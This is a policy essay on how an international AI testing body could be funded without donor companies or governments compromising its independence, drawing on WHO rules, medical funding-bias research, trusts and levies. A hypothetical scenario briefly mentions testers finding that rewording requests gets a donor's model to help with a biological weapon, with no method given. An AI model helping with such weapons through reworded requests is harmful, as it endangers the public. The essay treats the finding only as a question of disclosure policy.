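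The review covers papers up to early 2015, and Cochrane doesn't seem to have updated it since. A later study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, is consistent with the review's findings. Results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded only by companies (92%) and in 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80%). The study is weaker evidence on this question because the comparison leaves out trials with no company money, and successful trials are probably cited more.

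A simple calculation shows how much such a bias matters to a reader. Suppose half of all products work. Independent studies give a favourable result for 90% of the products that work and 30% of those that don't, or 60% overall. Company-funded studies give one for 95% and 57%, or 76% overall, which matches Cochrane's ratio. After a favourable independent study, the chance that the product works is 75%. After a favourable company-funded study, it is about 63%. The second study still tells the reader something, since the chance was 50% beforehand, but only about half as much. (Apart from the ratio, the numbers are invented.)

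Nobody appears to have made a comparable estimate for AI. It would require many similar tests, some with company support and some without, and AI models change too quickly for them to accumulate easily. A developer does have some of the same freedom as a drug company, because it can influence which version of a model an outsider tests, when, and for how long.

A 2025 overview by Bak-Coleman and colleagues offers an example from technology research of how methods can tilt a result. It compares two studies involving Meta. In a study of its platform's benefits for well-being, Meta's researchers accepted findings with up to a 10% probability of arising by chance if there were no real effect. In a study of the 2020 US election, conducted jointly with academics, people who left the platform cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump. The researchers applied a stricter test, which raised the probability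 of a chance result from 1.5% to 7.6%, and treated the effect as not significant. It would have counted as significant under the looser standard. Strict tests are good practice in a study that measures many outcomes at once, so the criticism applies to the lenient test in the well-being study.

### Counting company ties in AI research

Abdalla and Abdalla made the best-known early attempt to measure company funding in AI research. They named it after Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit scientists. They studied computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding they could trace, 19 (58%) had received a grant or award from a large technology company. Including support during graduate study and past jobs raised the figure to 32 (97%). They lacked this information for another 16 professors. If none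 of those 16 had any ties, the percentages would fall to 39% and 65%.

These figures count any grant at any point in a career, so they don't show that most ethicists depend on companies today. The same share of AI researchers in general, 58%, had received direct funding, so companies don't appear to have singled out ethicists. Abdalla and Abdalla didn't test whether funded professors reached different conclusions from unfunded ones, and they say they can't prove that companies intended to influence anyone.

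Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and others founded the Partnership on AI (PAI) in 2016 to develop good practice together with universities and campaign groups. Access Now, a human rights organisation, resigned in 2020, saying it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". Other non-profits stayed, so this was one member's judgement. But it suggests that an AI body could unwittingly make companies look responsible by listing them as supporters, whether or not they change what they do.

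Three newer studies use much larger collections of papers: *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025), *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025), and *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | Papers | Company ties |
|---|---|---|
| Bosten and Kleinberg | 58,687 on how computers process language | 28% had an author with a company affiliation; over a third did in 2024 |
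| Gnewuch and Ruas | About 49,800 from ten AI conferences | 10% of those from 2018–2022 acknowledged company funding |
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | 295 on social media in leading journals | 49% had an author with recent company funding, joint work or employment |

The percentages aren't comparable because each study defines a tie differently. The social media study is the smallest but the most detailed. Readers could have identified a company tie from the paper itself in only 20% of cases. Among 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had such ties. Disclosure is so patchy that even careful readers would badly underestimate the industry's role. Bak-Coleman and colleagues disclose that two of them belong to a university centre that has received money and cloud credits from Microsoft.

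The study also found that papers with company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. This would suit a company that prefers to blame its users. But companies may have supported scientists who were already interested in users, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

Company-funded AI papers are also cited more. Gnewuch and Ruas found that they averaged 304 citations, compared with 171 for papers with other funding and 49 for papers with no funding. Better data and more computing could explain much of the difference. None of the three studies measured whether the findings favoured the companies.

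Undisclosed company ties also appear in work meant to influence AI law. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that an article on AI policy had 17 authors, 5 of whom had company affiliations that the article didn't disclose. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research.

### The case for taking the support

A body that refused all help from companies might have little to study. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received a "railfree" version of the model and could read its raw chain of thought, the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers. Ordinary customers don't have access to either. Abdalla and Abdalla, who strongly criticize company funding, accept that critical research is nearly impossible unless companies open up their systems. They want laws that force companies to do so, but few such laws exist.

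Refusing company support can also exclude people. Adan and colleagues cite a UN estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have enough computing power for their work. An evaluator in Nairobi who turns down a company's computing credits to stay independent may be unable to run tests.

A study with company support should therefore often be compared with no study at all. In the calculation above, even the biased study raised the estimated chance that a product works from 50% to 63%, so a reader who knows about the bias is better off having the study. That defence fails if readers don't know about the bias, as with FrontierMath at first. It is also weaker when supported research replaces independent work that someone would otherwise have paid for.

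### Governments have companies to protect

Replacing company money with dues would remove only some conflicts of interest, because governments also want their own AI companies to succeed, for the sake of jobs, taxes and military power. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that evaluators' political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain than financial ones, and calls for more research on them.

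In June 2025, for example, the United States government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It also gave the centre the job of guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. That September the centre published tests in which models from the Chinese company DeepSeek performed worse and were less secure than American ones. The results may well be correct, but a Chinese official has the same reason to doubt them as an American official would have to doubt Beijing's tests of an American model.

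Joint testing doesn't necessarily solve this, because a few governments may do most of the testing. Adan and colleagues studied three exercises by an international network of AI safety institutes and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the 2025 exercise on AI agents. Kenya wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran a model, so it may have contributed to the test without being able to check the result.

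The body can also be more reluctant to offend a government that pays large dues than to offend a company. In the earlier examples, the United States and China each owed $66 million a year in dues, while a cloud provider's compute credits saved the body only $16 million. A director who is nervous about criticising a cloud provider has more reason to be nervous about criticising a developer whose government pays more than a fifth of the dues. Some observers suspected the WHO of this kind of caution towards China in early 2020.

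Governments' interests partly offset one another. The United States and China have no reason to shield each other's companies, such as DeepSeek and OpenAI, so each would notice if the body favoured the other's. Most members would have no leading developer and could side with whichever country had the better evidence.

Companies can exploit governments' interests too. The WHO inquiry found that tobacco companies lobbied delegates from developing countries, several of which grew tobacco, by arguing that smoking was a rich country's concern and that controls would ruin their farmers. The companies believed this lobbying led more of these delegates to oppose the WHO's resolutions. An AI company could make a similar argument to a country where it plans to build a data centre.

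### Which bodies are most exposed

The evidence is uneven, and some of the risks arise mainly when the body has to judge its own donors.

| Route of influence | Evidence from AI | Evidence from elsewhere | Mainly a problem when judging donors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Topics differ; cause unknown | Same pattern in social media research | No |
| Fear of losing a donor | Evaluators depend on companies; no proof that they softened findings | A tobacco company withdrew funding in retaliation | Yes |
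| Control over publication | Companies have approved reports and delayed disclosure | Not needed to show that it happens | Mostly |
| Privileged information | OpenAI could see most of FrontierMath | Tobacco companies obtained WHO documents | Mostly |
| Staff and later jobs | Ties exist; no proven effect | Tobacco companies paid consultants inside the WHO | Partly |
| Results that favour the funder | Not measured | Moderate evidence from medicine | Yes |

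In AI, only control over publication and privileged information are clearly documented, and nobody has shown that a company used either to change a conclusion or a score. The evidence that support makes findings more favourable comes from medicine. It is reasonable to infer the same for AI because the incentives are similar, but the size of the effect could be quite different.

A panel that summarises published research could accept some company support and worry mainly about its agenda and its authors' ties to companies. But a body that tests its donors' models would face every risk in the table.

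## Which rules could protect the body's independence, and what would they cost?

An AI body could adapt its rules on company support from WHO's. In May 2016 WHO's member states adopted the first comprehensive rules in the UN system on dealing with companies, foundations, universities and campaign groups. These rules, set out in the World Health Assembly's *Framework of engagement with non-State actors* (2016), ban several of the practices that let donors distort an organisation's work. But an AI body that copied them in full would lose most of what it could offer companies in return for their support.

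### WHO's rules on companies

| WHO's rule | Influence it blocks | Effect on an AI body |
|---|---|---|
| No company money or goods for setting standards | Standards that suit the donor | No donated compute for tests that feed into a safety standard |
| No money from a company with a direct commercial interest in a project's result | Results that favour the funder | No developer could donate money to test its own model |
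| No programme may depend on company support to continue | Fear of losing the donor | A limit on donated compute |
| No staff on loan from companies | Divided loyalties | No borrowed engineers |
| No privilege or advantage for the donor | Privileged information | No early results or reserved places on projects |

The ban on privileges would cause the most trouble. To follow it, an AI body would have to offer the same research access to every company, including those that give nothing, and companies would then have less reason to give. The ban on using company support for standards is broad, because WHO counts gathering information for a standard as part of setting it.

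WHO is less strict about payments that follow a rule. The framework exempts the flu scheme, in which manufacturers pay by formula, and lets WHO charge companies the cost of evaluating their products.

WHO's conditions for donated medicines would also work well for compute credits. WHO refuses products near the end of their shelf life, avoids donations that create a demand nobody can meet once they stop, and wants a plan for phasing each donation out.

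WHO has struggled to apply the framework. A 2019 evaluation examined how staff used the rules but did not judge the rules themselves. *19.5 Engagement with NSAs*, a set of notes by the People's Health Movement (PHM), a network of health activists, quotes its finding that staff applied the rules in an "ad hoc, fragmented and unsystematic manner". The evaluators blamed a lack of resources, among other things, and reported that staff saw WHO as "increasingly paralysed" by rules and resolutions of all kinds. WHO (2019) had already told its board that the people and money needed to check outside organisations "remain an issue".

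*Management of Conflicts of Interest in WHO's Consultative Processes* (Leung and Casswell, 2021) found similar failures when WHO consulted outsiders on alcohol policy. Organisations with known tobacco links took part in 2019 and 2020, although WHO bans all dealings with the tobacco industry. In 2020 WHO asked participants whether they had commercial interests in alcohol but didn't publish the answers.

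Companies can also give to the WHO Foundation, a separate charity set up in 2020 to raise money from sources that WHO can't approach directly. *Who funds the WHO Foundation?* (Maani, Adrion and Collin, 2025) reports $82.8 million in donations up to the end of 2023. Anonymous donors gave 62% of it, and their share rose from 34% in the first period studied to 87% in 2023. WHO itself names all its donors. The foundation's gift policy excludes only tobacco and firearms manufacturers. Donors earmarked just under $40 million for the foundation's own operations, so much of the money never reached WHO's programmes.

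These critics show that strict rules achieve little without staff to apply them, and that a charity raising money for the body can get around them, but none shows that a company changed a WHO recommendation. An AI body should apply its rules to any foundation that raises money in its name. It should also expect more pressure to relax them when money is short. In January 2026, when WHO was short of money, the NCD Alliance's *158th Executive Board Individual Statement* (2026) warned of a growing number of proposals involving companies. The alliance campaigns on chronic diseases, many of which are linked to tobacco, alcohol or unhealthy food.

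### Limits on donors and conditions

WHO's framework covers gifts from companies but not gifts from governments, which can be just as risky. Daugirdas (2021), in *Funding Global Governance*, outlines rules on donor numbers, shares and conditions that could fill this gap. Curl adopted these rules as recommendations, but Daugirdas thinks it is too early to propose exact wording, because outsiders know so little about how organisations handle donors informally. She would first make organisations disclose these informal practices.

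A minimum number of donors does little without a ceiling on each donor's share, because three donors can satisfy a three-donor rule even if one pays 98% of the cost. The UN's counter-terrorism office had several donors when Daugirdas wrote, but Qatar and Saudi Arabia supplied over 80% of its budget, and observers suspected that this made it reluctant to criticise abuses by governments. A ceiling of 25% would also ensure that there are at least four donors.

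Daugirdas reports that some WHO offices already try to avoid relying on a single donor for work on standards. Because WHO doesn't publish the earmarks on each gift, outsiders can't tell how often they succeed. She also worries that staff will make exceptions until they become normal, or that donors will state their conditions in conversation instead of in the contract.

Early UN development funds show how a ban on conditions can erode. They relied on voluntary contributions but barred donors from earmarking them. According to Columbia SIPA's *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations*, the UN began to relax the ban in the 1960s after countries such as the Netherlands and Sweden offered money for specific purposes. Neither country intended to weaken the UN's control over its spending. An AI body may likewise find it hardest to refuse a well-meaning company that proposes a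 useful project.

For compute, the ceiling matters more than the ban on earmarks, because credits from one provider are tied to that provider's machines even without an earmark. The Lowy Institute's *The donor dependency trap in multilateral finance* similarly argues that dependence on a few donors is a deeper problem for development banks and funds than earmarking.

If donors sit on the governing board, a cap on contributions should come with a cap on votes. Drawing on nine global funds for health, climate, infrastructure and technology, Velasco, Adan and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Financing the AI Triad* that no contributor hold more than 20% of the votes and that a fund keep enough cash for 12 months of planned payments. They describe their principles as hypotheses because nobody has yet tested them on a fund for AI.

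### Pooled funds

In a pooled fund, donors pay into one account and a separate committee chooses the projects. Staff can't tell whose money pays for their work, so they have less reason to worry about offending a particular donor. Donors also lose their say over which questions the body studies.

Since 1980, a committee of independent scientists has chosen the air pollution research at the Health Effects Institute in Boston, while the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle manufacturers have each provided about half of its core funding. In 2000 the institute published a reanalysis of two studies that had linked fine particles to early deaths. Industry groups had attacked both studies, but the reanalysis largely confirmed them. This is one case, but an important one, because the result was expensive for some of the institute's funders.

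A pool works best with cash because the source of a contribution in kind is hard to hide. Engineers who log in to Google's cloud know that Google provides it, and a developer can't give anonymous access to its own model. The body could ask companies for cash and rent its computing from the cheapest supplier. If a company would give only computing credits, a separate office could assign them to projects, so that the company at least couldn't choose which tests its credits funded.

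Pooling also doesn't hide the donors from the director, who has to ask them for more money. The public should always know who the donors are too, and the body can publish what each company gave even if nobody can trace a company's money to a project.

### A trust that the donor can't empty

Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust. The board reviews Meta's decisions about what users may post on Facebook and Instagram. According to the Oversight Board, Meta can't take the money back, and the trust can spend it only on the board. A company that is angry about a decision therefore can't withdraw what it has already paid.

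Meta put $130 million into the Oversight Board's trust at the start and in 2022 promised another $150 million. In 2024 it committed at least $30 million a year for three years, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. By 2025 the board had issued over 300 recommendations, and Meta had adopted about 75% of them. Advisory boards without such protection have sometimes ended much sooner. Google closed an AI ethics council a week after announcing it, according to *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023). But that dispute was about who sat on the council, so a trust might not have saved it.

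A trust protects only the money already in it. In 2026 Meta added $13 million to fund its Oversight Board, less than half of what it had promised for a single year. Paolo Carozza, the board's co-chair, wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that this would secure the board's work through 2028. But techyes' *Meta gives Oversight Board $13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (2026), citing the newsletter Platformer, reports that Meta had already reduced the board's funding that year and may still end it after 2028. Board members who want the work to continue have to think about the next payment, much as they would without a trust.

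A permanent endowment would solve this but would cost far more. A trust earning 4% a year would need $300 million to cover $12 million a year of computing from its returns. Companies could instead pay for five years at once, at a cost of about $60 million. A trust would have no use for credits that expire after a year.

### Disclosure and recusal

Disclosure is the cheapest safeguard. WHO keeps a public register of the outside organisations it works with and gives member states a summary of its checks on each one. An AI body could keep a similar register and add the terms of each gift, the hours of donated computing the body used, and any right the donor had to see a report before publication. Readers would then know which findings to treat with more caution.

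Disclosing a conflict of interest is a poor substitute for removing it, because knowing about a conflict doesn't always help people correct for it. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, volunteers guessed the value of coins in a jar with the help of advisers, some of whom earned more if the guesses were high. When those advisers had to reveal this, they exaggerated more, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

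Recusal removes the conflict of interest, at least for individuals, because a person with a tie to a company takes no part in decisions about that company. WHO asks its outside experts to declare their interests and can exclude them from a discussion. During the 2009 flu pandemic, however, it kept the names of its emergency committee secret, so outsiders could not check for ties to vaccine manufacturers. A later review found no wrongdoing but criticised the secrecy.

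Recusal would be awkward in AI because many experts have worked for the leading developers or own shares in them. If 7 members of a 12-person panel have a tie to at least one developer, only 5 can judge every model. The body could draw on a larger list of experts and pick a different panel for each company. It could also require new staff to sell their shares in AI developers, though some candidates would turn down the job.

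Moving publication decisions from whoever raises the money to a panel of scientists with fixed terms would be more useful than recusal rules. Recusal doesn't help when the whole organisation depends on a donor, because a director who steps aside from a decision is still responsible for the budget.

### Core work paid from dues

The body would be safest if it followed Curl's principle and paid for its essential work entirely from dues. If a company then withdrew its support, the body would lose only optional projects. The office of the UN's human rights chief, whose job includes criticising governments, is far from meeting this standard. According to Daugirdas, it got 63% of its $179 million budget from voluntary contributions in 2019. Its chiefs still criticise governments fairly often, so dependence doesn't always silence an organisation. But in 2017 Zeid Ra'ad al-Hussein, then the chief,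 announced that he wouldn't seek a second term, because he feared that seeking votes would mute him.

The cost depends on how much work the founders call essential. The testing body in the earlier example of compute credits used 15 million donated chip-hours, 8 million of them for tests it needed anyway. Buying those 8 million hours at $2 each would cost $16 million, nearly a third of its dues if they came to $50 million a year. Its members could pay more or accept fewer tests. The director could also meet the rule by calling fewer tests essential, without reducing the body's reliance on donations, so the governing board should approve the list.

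### How oil companies pay for spills

Governments could also make company payments compulsory. The best international precedent is the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which compensate fishermen, hotels and others for tanker spills when the shipowner's insurance isn't enough. Governments created the first fund in the 1970s, after the wreck of the Torrey Canyon off England.

Any company or other buyer that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member country in a year has to contribute. Each member government reports how much each receiver took in. The governments then decide how much money the main fund needs, and its secretariat in London bills the receivers directly. In a hypothetical year when the fund needs £15 million and receivers take in 1.5 billion tonnes, the charge would be a penny per tonne, and a refinery that received 10 million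 tonnes would owe £100,000.

Governments normally owe nothing themselves, but they must make sure that their companies pay, if necessary by imposing penalties. Companies have paid nearly everything the funds have billed. Reporting has been less reliable than payment, because some governments send their figures late or not at all. The members have therefore allowed the secretariat to bill on estimates.

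A company that pays into the oil spill compensation funds can't reduce its bill because it dislikes a decision, and it gets no vote in return for paying. The precedent is limited for AI because the United States and mainland China, which have most of the world's AI compute, stayed out of the main fund. The funds also compensate victims of spills rather than judge refineries, so companies have less reason to want influence over them than an AI developer would have to want influence over a body that judges its work.

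American drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration since 1992, and the fee for a typical new drug application is now more than $4 million. The money has helped the agency hire reviewers and decide faster. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the agency negotiates the terms with the industry first. Critics say this gives companies influence over the agency's priorities. An AI body could avoid such bargaining if the law set a permanent formula under which company contributions rose with inflation.

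### What audit fees would raise

Curl suggests yearly audit fees, a simple form of compulsory payment. He puts the price of an audit at about $200,000, but more recent evidence indicates that this would cover very little. METR's assessment of a single question at Anthropic took staff time worth roughly $210,000 at the pay assumed earlier, excluding the free tokens.

The next table tries other assumptions. The choice of ten companies, and of four questions twice a year, is illustrative.

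| Who pays and for what | Fee per company | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| 45 companies, Curl's estimate | $200,000 | $9 million |
| 10 leading developers, one METR-sized assessment | $210,000 | $2.1 million |
| 10 leading developers, four questions twice a year | $1.7 million | $17 million |
| 45 companies, at the cost of US financial reporting rules | $2.2 million | $99 million |

The last row uses Curl's figure for what listed American companies spend on average to comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law on financial reporting. Most of that probably goes on their own staff and systems, so the figure is a better guide to what large companies can afford than to a likely fee. The third row seems the most realistic for a body that examines only the most capable models. It would raise a third as much as dues of $50 million, but because the fees are set at cost, the body would spend nearly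 all of the money on audits and have little left for other work.

The body itself would also need to choose the auditors and the questions. If companies could choose among competing auditors, as they do for their financial accounts, they might favour more lenient ones.

### What law a levy would need

Unlike a fee at cost, a levy doesn't have to match the price of a particular audit. A chip would be the closest equivalent to a tonne of oil. To raise $50 million a year from the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents, an AI body would have to charge about $3 for each one. The five American companies that own 71% of the world's compute would pay about $36 million of the total. If the United States stayed out and the levy covered only chips in other countries, the rate would rise to about $10, still a tiny fraction of a chip's price.

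The treaty would have to specify who pays, on what basis, and the maximum rate. Each member would also need a national law that requires companies to report their chips or revenue, makes the levy a debt that courts can enforce, and gives companies a right of appeal. In the United States, bills that raise revenue must start in the House of Representatives, so a treaty approved only by the Senate probably couldn't impose a levy. In the EU, a tax generally needs the agreement of all 27 governments.

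A fee that only covers the cost of supervision is easier to adopt. Under its Digital Services Act, the EU charges the largest online platforms up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income to pay for supervising them. In September 2025, an EU court annulled the decisions that set the fees for Meta and TikTok, because the European Commission had set out its calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act. The court left the fees in place while the Commission corrected this. An AI body's founders should therefore put the whole formula in the law. A supervision fee couldn't easily fund other work, such as providing computing for poor countries.

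The EU's fee applies to foreign companies that serve European users. Members of an AI body could likewise charge any developer that sells in their markets, even if its home government hasn't joined. But the United States has threatened tariffs over other countries' taxes and rules on its technology companies, so smaller members might be afraid to collect the fee.

### A dangerous flaw in a donor's model

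Suppose the testing body with $50 million in dues gets 6 million of its 15 million chip-hours, or 40%, from one AI company. Its testers discover that people can get the company's newest model, which is already on sale, to help with a biological weapon by rewording their requests. The company says a fix will take four months and asks the body to say nothing until then. The company's agreement to supply compute is up for renewal in six weeks.

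Without safeguards, the decision falls to the director, who is also negotiating the renewal. Replacing the company's 6 million hours would cost $12 million a year, almost a quarter of the dues. If the body can't find that money, it will have to drop two-fifths of its testing, including tests of other companies' models that could be just as dangerous. An honest director could conclude that staying silent does less harm than losing those tests.

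Ban Ki-moon faced a similar choice as UN Secretary-General in 2016, after the UN listed the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen among those committing grave violations against children. Daugirdas recounts that Saudi Arabia threatened to stop funding UN programmes unless Ban removed the coalition from the list, and he did. He explained publicly that millions of other children would suffer if countries stopped paying. Ban was about to leave office, and a director who hoped to stay might never mention the threat. In the AI case, the body would most likely publish its report after the renewal, in milder language.

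A 25% ceiling would limit the company to 3.75 million hours. Replacing them would cost $7.5 million for a year, or about $1.9 million for three months. A modest reserve could cover those three months while the body looked for another supplier. The director would have much less to fear from publishing, but could still delay it.

The ceiling therefore needs a rule about timing, such as the 90-day limit on withholding safety flaws, applied equally to donors and other developers. The company in this case would get three months instead of four. A panel that raises no money could publish sooner if people were already exploiting the flaw. If the fix wasn't ready, the report would warn governments and customers that the safeguards fail, without explaining how to get past them.

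With a levy, the company would owe the same amount whatever the body published. The body would rent its computing from several suppliers, so it would no longer face a renewal date or the threat to 40% of its tests. The company could still sue, pay late or lobby for a lower rate, but these tactics would take time, and other companies and governments would probably notice.

| | Hours the company can withdraw | Cost of replacing them for a year | Who controls access to its next model |
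|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 6 million | $12 million | The company |
| Ceiling of 25% | 3.75 million | $7.5 million | The company |
| Levy | None | None | The company, unless the law requires access |

Even with a levy, the company could refuse to let the body test its next model before release. The testers could buy access to the public version, but they would find its flaws only after the release. Governments that pass a levy should therefore require pre-release access for testing in the same law.

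### What the safeguards cost

The ceiling would force the body in this example to turn down 2.25 million hours of compute from its largest donor. Buying those hours would cost $4.5 million a year if no other company offered them free. A ceiling of 10% would protect the body better but leave it 4.5 million hours short, which would cost $9 million to replace. Only a few companies have large amounts of compute to give, so a low ceiling could exclude most of what is on offer.

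Checking donors costs much less. If the body receives 40 offers a year and spends 15 working days on each, it needs about three full-time staff. At $150,000 each, they would cost $450,000 a year, less than 1% of its dues. WHO left this work short of staff, but an AI body would have little excuse for doing the same.

Delay may be a bigger problem than the expense. If a check takes eight weeks and a developer offers an unreleased model three weeks before launch, the body can't test the model before it launches. The body could avoid this delay by approving each major developer once a year under a standard agreement. WHO already allows a shorter check for repeated or low-risk dealings. Levies would take even longer to set up, since each member has to pass a law, so a new body would probably depend on dues and capped gifts for its first few years.

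Strict rules may also reduce model access. METR got its desks and access to internal tools at Anthropic through a voluntary agreement, and a company that has to pay a levy might offer an international body only what the law requires. Companies could also take their models to private evaluators that let them approve reports before publication. Daugirdas fears that international organisations will compete in a similar way, each relaxing its rules to attract donors. Governments could limit such competition among evaluators by accepting safety evaluations only from organisations, public or private, that meet the same standards of independence.
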